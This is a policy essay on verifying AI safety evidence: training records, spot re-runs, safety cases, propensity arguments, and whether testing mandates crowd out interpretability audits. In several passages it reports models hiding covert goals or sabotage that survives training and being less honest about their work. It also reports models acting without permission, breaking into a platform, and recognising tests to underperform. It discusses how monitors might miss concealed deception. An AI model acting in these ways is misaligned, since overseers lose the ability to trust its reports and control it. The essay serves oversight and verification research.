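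Spot re-runs test the record against the model's weights. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments, and records the data, settings and random seeds for each. A checker picks segments at random, repeats the training from the saved start, and compares the result with the saved end. If the developer falsified a share $f$ of the segments, the chance that $k$ re-runs include at least one of them is approximately

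$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If the developer falsified 8% of the segments ($f$ = 8%), re-running 36 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment. In a run of 1,000 equal segments, this would take 3.6% of the original computing. But if the developer falsified only one segment, the checker would have to re-run 950 for the same chance. Even one segment could matter, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviors in some AuditBench models with only 3,000 conversations.

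Exactly repeating a training run is also difficult. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences accumulate, so a re-run can end with slightly different weights even when the developer is honest. If the checker tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer may be able to hide a change within them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved this problem for two small models, the larger with 117 million parameters, by training at higher precision and recording how the computer rounded its results. Reinforcement learning adds another complication because the model produces its own training material by random sampling. The checker has to replay the stored attempts and scores, then separately confirm that the grader would have given those scores.

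In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to reduce the amount of retraining. "Proof of training data" is their term for any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. One of their tests relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. The verifier compares a checkpoint's performance on the data the developer claims to have just used with its performance on other data. If the expected advantage is missing, the claim is probably false. In their protocol, the developer also commits to a random seed in advance, so that it can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

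The protocol caught a wide variety of attacks in experiments, but it is still a research method. The performance test is also better at detecting data the developer falsely claims to have used than a small amount of data left out of the record, because the verifier does not have the omitted text to test.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a developer demonstrate that it trained a model correctly on a particular dataset without revealing the model or the data. They require far too much computation for frontier models. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many parameters and train for many steps. Even a perfect proof would only show that the weights came from the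 data, so somebody would still have to examine the data and rewards to learn whether they encouraged deception.

### An argument that a model does not deceive its operators

A training record alone can't establish that a model does not tend to deceive its operators. That claim needs several kinds of evidence, and it must be precise enough to refute. OpenAI defines covert actions as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", which is a workable definition of deception. A developer that wants its staff to use a new model as a programming agent could claim, for example, that the model takes covert actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its programming tasks.

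Apollo's pilot at OpenAI provides a real structure for the argument. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' control, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcements. Adapted to deception, they are:

1. Training did not reward deception.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit it.
3. The model has not deceived anyone during internal use.
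4. Monitors would detect reasoning about deception.

For the claim about training, the developer's staff might read 3,000 randomly chosen episodes and find none that rewarded deception. That would put the share of such episodes below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, but a run of 10 million episodes could still include up to about 10,000 of them. The staff should therefore also search for likely cases, such as episodes in which the model reported passing tests but the log shows no tests. This evidence depends on the staff being able to recognise deception. A batch of high-scoring false reports would defeat the claim.

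The tests would put the model under pressure to deceive, perhaps by giving it an impossible task or an embarrassing mistake to report. Auditors would be assuming that these scenarios resemble the real job closely enough for the results to apply to it. They would repeat some of the tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. If suppression caused a large rise in deception and random interventions did not, the developer could no longer rely on the clean results.

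For internal use, 3,000 independent tasks with no covert action detected would be just enough to support the 1-in-1,000 limit if the monitor caught everything. If it caught only half of covert actions, the developer would need 6,000 such tasks. One confirmed case in 3,000 tasks would raise the upper limit to about 0.16% even with a perfect monitor, so the developer would have to withdraw the claim or collect more evidence.

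The claim about detectability depends on the training record. To support it, the developer would show that no grader received the model's reasoning, that the model is poor at controlling its reasoning on request, and that the monitor catches known examples of deception. Discovering an accident like Anthropic's would seriously weaken this claim, and would also weaken the claims about tests and internal use wherever the monitor had relied on the model's reasoning.

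The sub-claims depend on each other, so a reader should not multiply their strengths. Suppose the initial chance of a deceptive tendency is 10%, and the developer has clean results from tests, internal use and the model's reasoning. Each result is five times as likely for an honest model as for a deceptive one. If the results were independent, together they would be 125 times as likely for an honest model, and the chance of a deceptive tendency would fall below 0.1%. But if 20% of deceptive models can conceal their deception in all three settings, the combined results can be at most five times as likely for an honest model, as with repeated testing, and the chance stays at about 2%. A sound training record is valuable here because a finished model, however skilled at concealment, can't change which behavior the graders rewarded months earlier.

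### Safety cases and model organisms

In a safety case, this argument is part of the larger decision about whether to use the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, lists four components: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. "The developer tested the model with the best available techniques" doesn't qualify because it describes a process.

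The objective for the programming agent might be that using it will not cause serious harm. The argument about deception would support one part of that objective. Another part would be that sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and human review would limit the damage if the agent did deceive someone. With both parts, a reader can judge whether 1 covert action in 1,000 tasks is tolerable. That rate may be tolerable if a person reviews every change to the code, but not if the agent can delete backups.

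The scope defines where the conclusion holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to a given context. If the company gave the agent to its finance department, it would have to check whether the tests and internal use still supported the claim.

Arguments about propensity become more important when a developer can no longer argue, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that its model is incapable of serious harm. In 2024, Anthropic wrote hypothetical safety cases for this situation. These assume that the developer cannot rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could underperform on purpose or undermine monitoring.

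Model organisms can test some of the assumptions in such a case. A developer can train a model to deceive, run the monitor on it, and count how many deceptive acts the monitor catches. This gives the catch rate that the argument about internal use depends on, at least for deception similar to what the developer trained into the model.

They can also show whether a developer's remedy removes a flaw or only suppresses it. In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, researchers gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then trained it against covert behavior. The Decoder reports that the training suppressed the goal without fully erasing it, and that adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back. If a training record shows that the developer found a problem and trained against it, passing a repeat of the original test is therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone.

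The same study found that the gains from safety training can diminish. When researchers further trained a model only for performance, covert actions increased again. A developer making a propensity argument should therefore specify the exact checkpoint it covers and re-examine the argument after any substantial further training.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most safety arguments support a decision to release or use a finished model. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the idea earlier in development, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered further evidence of alignment, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any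 frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

Several of the guidelines would produce much of the training record described above. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that developers would review datasets both automatically and by hand, use agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and preserve agents' transcripts from training, evaluation and internal use. The Indian Express adds that automated graders should not have access to the model's reasoning, and that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress.

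Other guidelines cover how the company would judge the safety case. A colleague would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team would have to respond. A research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and each could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to verify its contents. If a new problem threatened to invalidate the safety case, the company would follow a plan to pause all affected runs.

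After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find the cause, such as removing one suspected part of training to see whether the misbehavior disappears. The company would publish the conclusions. These experiments could add a causal explanation to the training record, which otherwise only describes what happened, although repeating large parts of a frontier training run would be expensive.

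The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them and still lack a safety case for using or releasing the model. They are also the company's own rules, and its executives hold the vetoes. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full implementation would be far better than current practice but still would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count an attempt or intention to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons.

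That same week, propensity evidence contributed to OpenAI's decision to cancel the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. In a quote Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A few clear failures can show that a model has a bad tendency, so OpenAI did not need a long argument to reach this decision.

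### Objections to propensity arguments

A developer can easily make a propensity argument persuasive, because it knows far more than its readers and chooses which evidence to include. It also usually wants to proceed. But drawing conclusions from test scores takes an argument too, and outsiders can challenge that argument more easily if the developer writes it down, as Google DeepMind did.

A developer can make its argument harder to adjust to fit the results by stating in advance which results would defeat it. A written dissent also helps, though less when the dissenter works for the same company. Apollo, an outside assessor, has more freedom under its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns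 from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers should be able to tell where the evidence has gaps, even if they can't see what is missing.

Another objection is that evidence from one model may not apply to the next. One test in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview started models partway through a task that already included small acts of sabotage against research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 12% for an earlier checkpoint of the same model and 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone relying on the Opus 4.6 result would have underestimated Mythos Preview's rate by more than half.

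This objection also limits what comparisons between models can show. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. That is reassuring only to the extent that those models were safe. A developer can use experience with earlier models to decide how suspicious to be at first and which tests to choose, but it has to repeat the tests and recalibrate the monitors for the new model.

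A model's tendencies also vary with context, so it may be honest as a programming assistant and reckless in a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic describes the behavior in its 2026 incidents as partly a willingness to take harmful actions in "the narrow pursuit of a task", which a test of routine office work could easily miss. A developer can narrow its claim and enforce the narrower scope with technical limits, such as blocking internet access. This works reasonably well for an internal programming agent, but much less well for a general-purpose model that millions of people use in ways the developer did not foresee. The developer of such a model needs to keep monitoring it and commit to restricting or withdrawing it if the results contradict the argument.

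## The argument that mandated testing crowds out other evidence

Current rules give behavioral tests a much larger role than internal model audits, training records or propensity arguments. Some critics argue that a developer that can comply by running tests has little reason to pay for anything else, so the newer methods will never become good enough for regulators to accept. Others reply that regulators rely on tests mainly because the alternatives do not work well enough yet.

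### A definition and a test

Crowding out happens when rules reward one kind of evidence and so displace another. A shortage of internal audits does not prove that mandated testing caused it, because immature methods, withheld access or a lack of trained people could produce the same shortage. One way to tell these explanations apart is to consider whether the shortage would persist if a rule gave internal audits the same credit as tests.

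| Cause of the shortage | What would probably happen if audits got the same credit |
|---|---|
| Crowding out | Developers would produce more audits |
| Immaturity | Developers might submit more audits, but these would still not support the claims |
| Lack of access | Outsiders could do no more than before unless developers also had to share activations |
| Scarce staff | Little would change until more people had learned the methods |

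Several causes can act at the same time, and crowding out could make the others worse. For example, few people will train to audit model internals if nobody is hiring for that work.

A testing mandate crowds out newer evidence if more of that evidence would exist with no mandate or with a differently worded one. These two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a developer spends 100 staff-weeks a year on safety evidence, 80 on tests and 20 on internal audits. A testing mandate then leads it to spend 130 weeks on tests and 30 on audits. Auditing has increased by half compared with no mandate. But if a differently worded mandate would have led to 60 weeks of audits, the actual wording has displaced 30 of them. A legislator who has already decided to regulate needs the comparison between wordings.

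The result also depends on the alternative wording. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) criticises rules that rely on testing before release and argues for replacing them with continuous assessment of what systems do in real use. That would not obviously produce more internal audits. Stoica chairs Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

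The full crowding-out argument has four premises:

1. Rules reward the tests they list with legal certainty.
2. Developers and evaluators put their limited time and access where the reward is.
3. Methods mature only with use, access and demand.
4. Later rules copy earlier ones, and recognition of results between countries makes change costlier.

If the first two are true, they explain a shortage today. The other two are needed to explain why it would last.

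### Legal certainty for listed tests

The EU Code's examples of model evaluations include benchmarks, red-teaming and several other tests, but not interpretability. A company's lawyers can therefore be confident that the AI Office will recognise a benchmark as an evaluation, but they have to guess how it would treat an audit of a model's internals.

Even a good audit may add little to a compliance case that already looks strong. Suppose the company thinks tests alone give it a 95% chance of satisfying the AI Office, and adding an audit would raise this to 97%. If satisfying the Office is worth €50 million to the company, the audit is worth €1 million for compliance, before subtracting its cost. If the Office had instead made clear that tests alone would often be too little for claims about hidden objectives, the company might put its chances at 60% without an audit and 90% with one, which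 would make the same audit worth €15 million.

The Code's requirement to give evaluators "appropriate" access may work in a similar way. It allows for best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. They think the lowest level might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. On their reading, which is not the Commission's, a developer could sometimes meet the standard without giving evaluators access to any of the model's activations.

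One reply is that the Code's list is open-ended, so an audit of a model's internals can also count as an evaluation. The legal certainty comes mostly from signing the Code, and a signatory doesn't lose it by also auditing internals.

The first premise is therefore too strong as a statement about European law. It may still be right about what companies expect, which depends on how officials respond to unfamiliar evidence. Companies have had little chance to see how they respond, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. The premise fits China's security standard better, since providers there must meet fixed pass rates and cannot substitute other evidence. It hardly fits California's SB 53, which prescribes no tests.

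### Where limited time and access go

Outside evaluators have very little time, so they have to choose which work to do. According to the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5. An evaluator with eight days will probably use tests that already exist.

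Official advice may reinforce this choice. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision their work will inform and what results would change it, then start with lightweight testing to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, summarises this advice. The advice is sensible, but if the decision is whether a developer has fulfilled a duty to run tests, it leads evaluators towards more tests.

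Developers also have limited capacity. Charnock and colleagues point out that deeper access requires legal, technical and physical safeguards, and that a company may lack staff with the time or experience to set them up. If a rule requires some of that work for one kind of evaluation, the company may do it only for that kind.

But developers have reasons to restrict access under any testing rule. An evaluator can use the probabilities a model returns to infer details of its architecture. A version of the model that never refuses could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, partly by letting evaluators run certain internal analyses through an interface without handing over the weights. A company that disagrees would withhold activations whatever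 the testing rule said. Brundage and colleagues describe grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited", and developers still decide what access outsiders get.

The timing also makes rules a weak explanation for these short evaluations. All three took place before the AI Office had enforcement powers, and METR's work on GPT-5 began in July 2025, before the Act's duties for such models applied.

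Changes in the laboratories' research also count against the second premise. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers adopted their "pragmatic" approach because of poor experimental results, which would have been just as poor without a testing mandate. Anthropic signed the same Code as Google and has kept using internal methods in its system cards. If the Code's treatment of tests were the main influence on this research, the two companies should have moved in the same direction. Comparing two companies can't rule out a smaller effect on both, though.

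### Whether methods need demand to mature

Auditors learn how often a method fails by using it on many models. In the sandbagging game, the blue team did not trust a correct probe reading, and a long record of results on similar models might have helped. Outsiders currently have trouble building such a record. Seth and Sankarapu note that the best published results on deception probes and hidden objectives depended on weights, activations or data that independent verifiers do not get under present rules.

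The history of interpretability suggests that researchers can invent new methods without demand from regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts some of it in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found individual neurons in vision models that responded to cars or wheels. They later used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They did this out of scientific curiosity and concern about safety, and Amodei adds that academics can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources.

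Amodei also mentions commercial demand for interpretability, which Anthropic planned to apply in industries where customers value explanations. The law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, and he describes the opacity of AI models as a legal barrier to using them for mortgage assessment. That rule creates demand for internal methods, even though it doesn't mention them, because it specifies what lenders must be able to show.

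The word "only" in the third premise is therefore wrong. A narrower version is easier to defend: researchers can invent a method without a regulator's help, but measuring its error rates on frontier models requires access to those models and someone who needs the results.

A testing mandate might create some of this need. The EU Code requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model recognises a test and underperforms. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with evaluation awareness, including awareness that the model does not mention in its written reasoning. It gives the example of steering, which Anthropic used to suppress Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. Apollo warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from that access, but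 its argument is good.

In economists' terms, steering of this kind complements behavioral testing because it makes the tests more informative, so requiring more tests could make companies want more steering. An audit that searches a model for an unknown objective is closer to a substitute, since it competes with testing for the same staff and the same weeks before release. A testing mandate could therefore encourage the internal methods that improve tests and still crowd out independent audits. Counting all uses of interpretability together would hide this difference.

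So far, official bodies have asked for only modest use of even the complementary methods. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. The guide advises them to report evaluation awareness when a model expresses it. It warns that a model may be aware without expressing it, but treats measuring unexpressed awareness as an open research problem.

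### Copying between rules

The EU Code inherited some of its emphasis on tests from the AI Act, according to one participant in a debate about its drafting. In spring 2025, the Commission was collecting comments on its guidelines for general-purpose models. In the LessWrong forum post *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a contributor urged safety researchers to respond, and complained in the comments that the third draft of the Code did not mention interpretability and was vague about how developers should document misalignment.

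Ariel, a commenter whose organisation had supported the Code, replied that it mentioned evaluations mainly because the Act did. Ariel wrote that the Code was supposed to be based on outcomes and could not prescribe interpretability, and that it probably shouldn't anyway because the techniques were not yet good enough to make mandatory.

According to this reply, evaluations entered the Code because legislators had already put them in the Act, and interpretability stayed out partly because it was immature. The first explanation supports the premise about copying, while the second supports the opposing view. Both are plausible, though they come from one supporter's account and not an official history. The original post also raised a milder possibility in its question about which interpretability audits should qualify as ways to mitigate systemic risk. Ariel's objection to mandatory techniques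 does not apply to optional ones that earn credit.

Copying between countries is easier to trace. The network behind the July guide began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, hosted a meeting of the network in San Diego. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, such as its draft practices for automated benchmarks. The July guide explicitly builds on NIST's guidance and repeatedly refers readers to it for details.

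So far, the members have harmonised how to run tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement from the San Diego meeting, all about evaluations, including setting clear objectives, making results reproducible, reporting uncertainty, and testing in different languages and cultures. Two papers from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describe two of the network's joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers one that examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers another that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems.

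The July guide is narrower than this programme. It covers automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities, in which software or another model grades the answers. Its practical instructions include a suggested split of the questions, with two to five for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. The guide excludes propensity evaluations, red-teaming, agentic evaluations and studies of human uplift, and it neither covers internal audits nor lists them among its exclusions.

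A new evaluation company could follow this guide and produce respectable capability scores quite quickly. The guide has no equivalent instructions for an internal audit, and this gap may grow if later rules refer to it. NAAIMES warns in the guide of a related danger within testing, that automation can create "selection pressure" towards things a machine can easily score, at the expense of what the evaluator wants to measure.

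But this is voluntary guidance for evaluators, and it covers automated tests first because new evaluators will probably start with them. The network may cover other methods later, and UK AISI expects it to pay particular attention to agents next. Several of the agreed principles would also improve internal audits. An auditor who looks for a feature linked to deception should, like a tester, state the objective in advance, report the uncertainty and let others repeat the work. Legislators also do not always copy earlier laws, since California passed SB 53 after the EU had adopted both the Act and the Code, and still left the choice of methods to developers.

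The claim about recognition between countries is mostly a forecast. Under mutual recognition, one country would accept a test done under another's rules without repeating it. The July guide is meant to make evaluations comparable, which would be a step towards this, but it contains no promise to accept anyone else's results. Such agreements would save developers a lot of repeated work. They would also give developers a new reason to prefer the recognised tests, because a benchmark accepted in ten jurisdictions would be more useful to them than an internal audit accepted in one. All ten jurisdictions would then have to agree before the list of recognised tests could change.

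### The incentive gradient

Seth and Sankarapu call their version of the argument an "incentive gradient". They describe three pressures that favour quick and simple checks. Companies want to deploy soon, governments want their countries to be competitive, and behavioral proxies are easier to work with than internal evidence. Once rules accept these proxies as evidence, later rules will probably do the same.

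Seth and Sankarapu cite several signs that governments and laboratories have turned away from deeper verification. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and CAISI replaced the American safety institute. The international AI summits shifted their emphasis from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. Several large laboratories other than Anthropic became less ambitious about interpretability. They acknowledge that each change at the institutes and summits had its own cause.

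The paper does not claim a causal direction for the feedback between rules and evidence. It presents the loop as a reason to expect the gap to persist, "not as a proven causal mechanism". It describes its claim that the gap is widening as qualitative because it has no data on how the methods matured over time.

Most of the gradient is also not crowding out as defined above, because the three pressures would exist without a testing mandate. A company in a hurry would choose benchmarks over internal audits even in an unregulated market. The crowding-out argument needs the last step, in which rules accept the proxies and so discourage alternatives, but Seth and Sankarapu claim the least for that step.

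They also say they would substantially revise their view if pilot projects over two to three years showed that internal methods were no better than well-designed behavioral tests at telling aligned models from subtly misaligned ones. That result would weaken the case against testing mandates too, because even if the rules had displaced internal methods, the loss to safety would have been small.

### Disclosure instead of a mandate

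In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that governments should encourage but not require internal audits. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He was willing to bet that this would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he opposed mandating such scans while the method was so undeveloped, writing that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

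He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly calls for lightweight standards that can change as best practices emerge.

A disclosure rule largely avoids the first premise because it gives listed tests no special status. But it is a weak incentive, since a company that does no interpretability work can comply by disclosing its other practices, and readers may not know enough to object. Amodei also had a commercial interest, as he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a unique advantage over its competitors. The contributor who started the LessWrong exchange liked the proposal but agreed that such disclosure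 would not be very useful at that stage for a code based on outcomes.

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would have the power to block a release. His outline refers to "technical testing and auditing" without specifying the methods, so an assessor could use internal evidence. But if legislators wrote only "testing" into a statute, the people drafting the detailed rules could face the same situation Ariel said the drafters of the EU Code had faced.

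In the same essay, Amodei suggests a way to avoid this, though he is writing about drugs. He urges medical regulators to work out now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI-based methods, such as toxicity predictions that would reduce the need to test drugs on several animal species. Agencies could then adopt the methods as soon as they work. His section on AI regulation does not ask for similar preparation for internal audits.

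### Animal tests in American drug law

American drug law offers a partial test of the argument, because Congress changed the wording that critics blamed for holding back alternatives to animal tests. Before trying a new drug on people, a company must submit safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The statute used to call this evidence "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)". The U.S. Senate's *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* replaced the phrase with "nonclinical tests". President Biden signed the act into law on 29 December 2022, according to the Center for a Humane Economy (2023), which campaigned for it.

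People disagree about what the old wording required. Critser (2023), in *FDA Modernization Act 2.0*, a post on a toxicology policy blog, reports that it was understood as a requirement to test on animals. Williams, in a law article, also writes that the amendment removed a federal requirement, although she complains that it does not go far enough. But EARA, a European association that supports animal research, points out in its own *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* that drug researchers could already use non-animal methods. NABR, an American trade body for animal research, describes the amendment as a clarification and reports that an FDA spokesperson said the law did not change the regulatory process for drugs.

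Both sides may be partly right. The FDA may have been free to accept other evidence while companies assumed that an application without animal tests would fail. A company that had already spent years on a drug would have had little reason to test that assumption. The drug statute's wording could then have discouraged alternatives without forbidding them. The worry about the EU Code's examples is similar, although the Code's list is more clearly optional than the statute's old parenthesis.

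Events after the amendment suggest that the statute was not the only obstacle. The FDA's own regulations still referred to animal tests. In November 2023, the Center for a Humane Economy wrote to the agency about updating them, and complained that an earlier approach had received two interim replies but no substantive answer. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, a further bill that has passed the Senate would require the FDA to replace references to animal tests in several parts of the regulations. The trade journalist Buntz reports that the FDA would have one year to issue the new rule.

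Old regulations are evidence of agency habit, but they don't prove that habit was the main problem. NABR cites the FDA as saying that many procedures meant to reduce animal testing are still in development. It also argues that researchers ultimately need to test a drug in a whole living body, because organs affect each other in ways that cells on a chip may not reproduce. NABR represents organisations that use animals in research, so it has an interest in this conclusion, just as the campaigners have an interest in blaming the law. None of these accounts gives figures for how often companies relied on alternatives before and after 2022. Without those figures, nobody can tell from this case how much the law's wording, agency habit and the immaturity of the alternatives were each to blame.

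It does support a limited conclusion about AI, which is that adding interpretability to the EU Code's list of examples might have little effect if officials continued to expect benchmarks and nobody updated the templates and guidance they used. But the AI Office has been enforcing its rules for only a few months, so changing its expectations now should be easier than it has been at an agency that has reviewed animal studies for decades.

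### Data that could measure crowding out

The most direct measure would be the share of outside evaluations in which the evaluator had access to activations. Researchers could record this on a common scale by using the three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues. They would also need to know how often evaluators asked for activations and how often developers refused. Frequent refusals would point to lack of access as the explanation. If evaluators rarely asked, a more likely explanation would be immature methods, scarce skills or a lack of reward.

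Some of these data are already public, since system cards and evaluators' reports often mention time and access. But the public record has gaps. For example, Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors. The AI Office could use signatories' reports to fill some of the gaps, and publish the totals without identifying companies.

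A rising or falling share would not be enough, because methods improve and companies change their policies for other reasons. Researchers would need a comparison group, which is hard to find when most leading developers have signed the same Code. A revision of the Code could provide one. Suppose the revised text named internal audits as an example for loss of control but left the wording on cyberattacks unchanged. Researchers could then compare how the share $s$ of evaluations using activations changed for each risk:

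$$D = (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}} - (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})_{\text{cyber}}.$$

If the share rose from 10% to 40% for loss of control and from 10% to 20% for cyberattacks, $D$ would be 20 percentage points. This would suggest that the old wording had held internal methods back, unless those methods had also improved faster for loss of control than for cyberattacks. If $D$ were close to zero, the wording probably had not mattered much.

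The yearly sample would be small, because few companies fall under the safety chapter. If 3 of 20 evaluations in a year used activations, the share would be 15%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 36%. Researchers would need several years of data to detect anything but a large change.

Staff time would be a useful second measure because it would show whether a mandate had moved people from internal audits to tests or increased the work on both. Companies could report staff-weeks for each kind of evidence, listing internal methods that support a behavioral test separately from independent audits. If these were combined, growth in the first could hide a decline in the second.

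Regulators could also report how they use unfamiliar evidence. According to Animal Wellness Action's *FDA Modernization Act 3.0 Fact Sheet* (2024), an earlier version of the second drug bill would have required the FDA to publish an annual analysis of how well its process for qualifying non-animal methods was working. The AI Office could similarly publish how many submissions relied on internal audits or training records, how often this evidence changed its assessment, and why it rejected any of it. If it rejected most audits because their error rates were unknown, that would support the immaturity explanation. If it regularly accepted audits but developers still rarely submitted them, the next step would be to find out whether developers knew that it accepted them.

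## What makes safety evidence verifiable

A regulator that rejects internal audits because nobody knows how often they are wrong should ask the same question about benchmarks. Without one standard for all kinds of evidence, it may hold new methods to a rule that familiar ones also break. Safety evidence is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. It concerns the model that people actually use.
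2. It could have come out against the claim.
3. Another party can reproduce it.
4. Somebody has measured its error rates.
5. The developer cannot easily optimize for it, which would mean improving the result without making the model safer.

Evidence can meet all five criteria and still be unimportant, as the results of a spelling test might be. A claim may be true even if its evidence doesn't meet the criteria, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for it.

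### How the four kinds of evidence score

The scores in this table are judgments about common practice in 2026. A careful developer could do better on several of them.

| Condition | Behavioral evaluation | Internal model audit | Training record | Propensity argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the model in use | Mostly; testers sometimes get an early version | Mostly; auditors sometimes get an early version | Partly; the same data could produce different models | Partly; it often relies on earlier models |
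| Could have come out against the claim | Yes for capabilities, partly for hidden objectives | Partly; auditors often can't tell what a finding means | Partly; a log can reveal rewarded deception if the developer logged it | Only if the developer says in advance what would defeat it |
| Another party can reproduce it | Partly; developers often withhold prompts and scoring rules | Rarely; outsiders seldom get activations | Partly, through spot re-runs | No; a second reader may weigh the same facts differently |
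| Measured error rates | Partly; for common misbehavior but not for concealment | Partly; mostly for planted behaviors | No; nobody knows how often records omit something important | No |
| Hard to optimize for | No for public tests, partly for private ones | Partly; training can affect the internals too | Partly; past entries are hard to alter but easy to leave out | No; the developer chooses the evidence |

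Testers and internal auditors both examine a particular trained model, which is an advantage over reading about how it was made. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the result also depends on the architecture, the learning algorithm and many settings. A training record therefore needs something that ties it to the final weights.

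The model that outsiders examine may not be the one in use. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and a model can change between such a checkpoint and its release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compute statistical signatures of the model they examined to confirm that it matches the deployed one.

A company's staff also use models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A claim about internal use concerns whichever version the staff are running.

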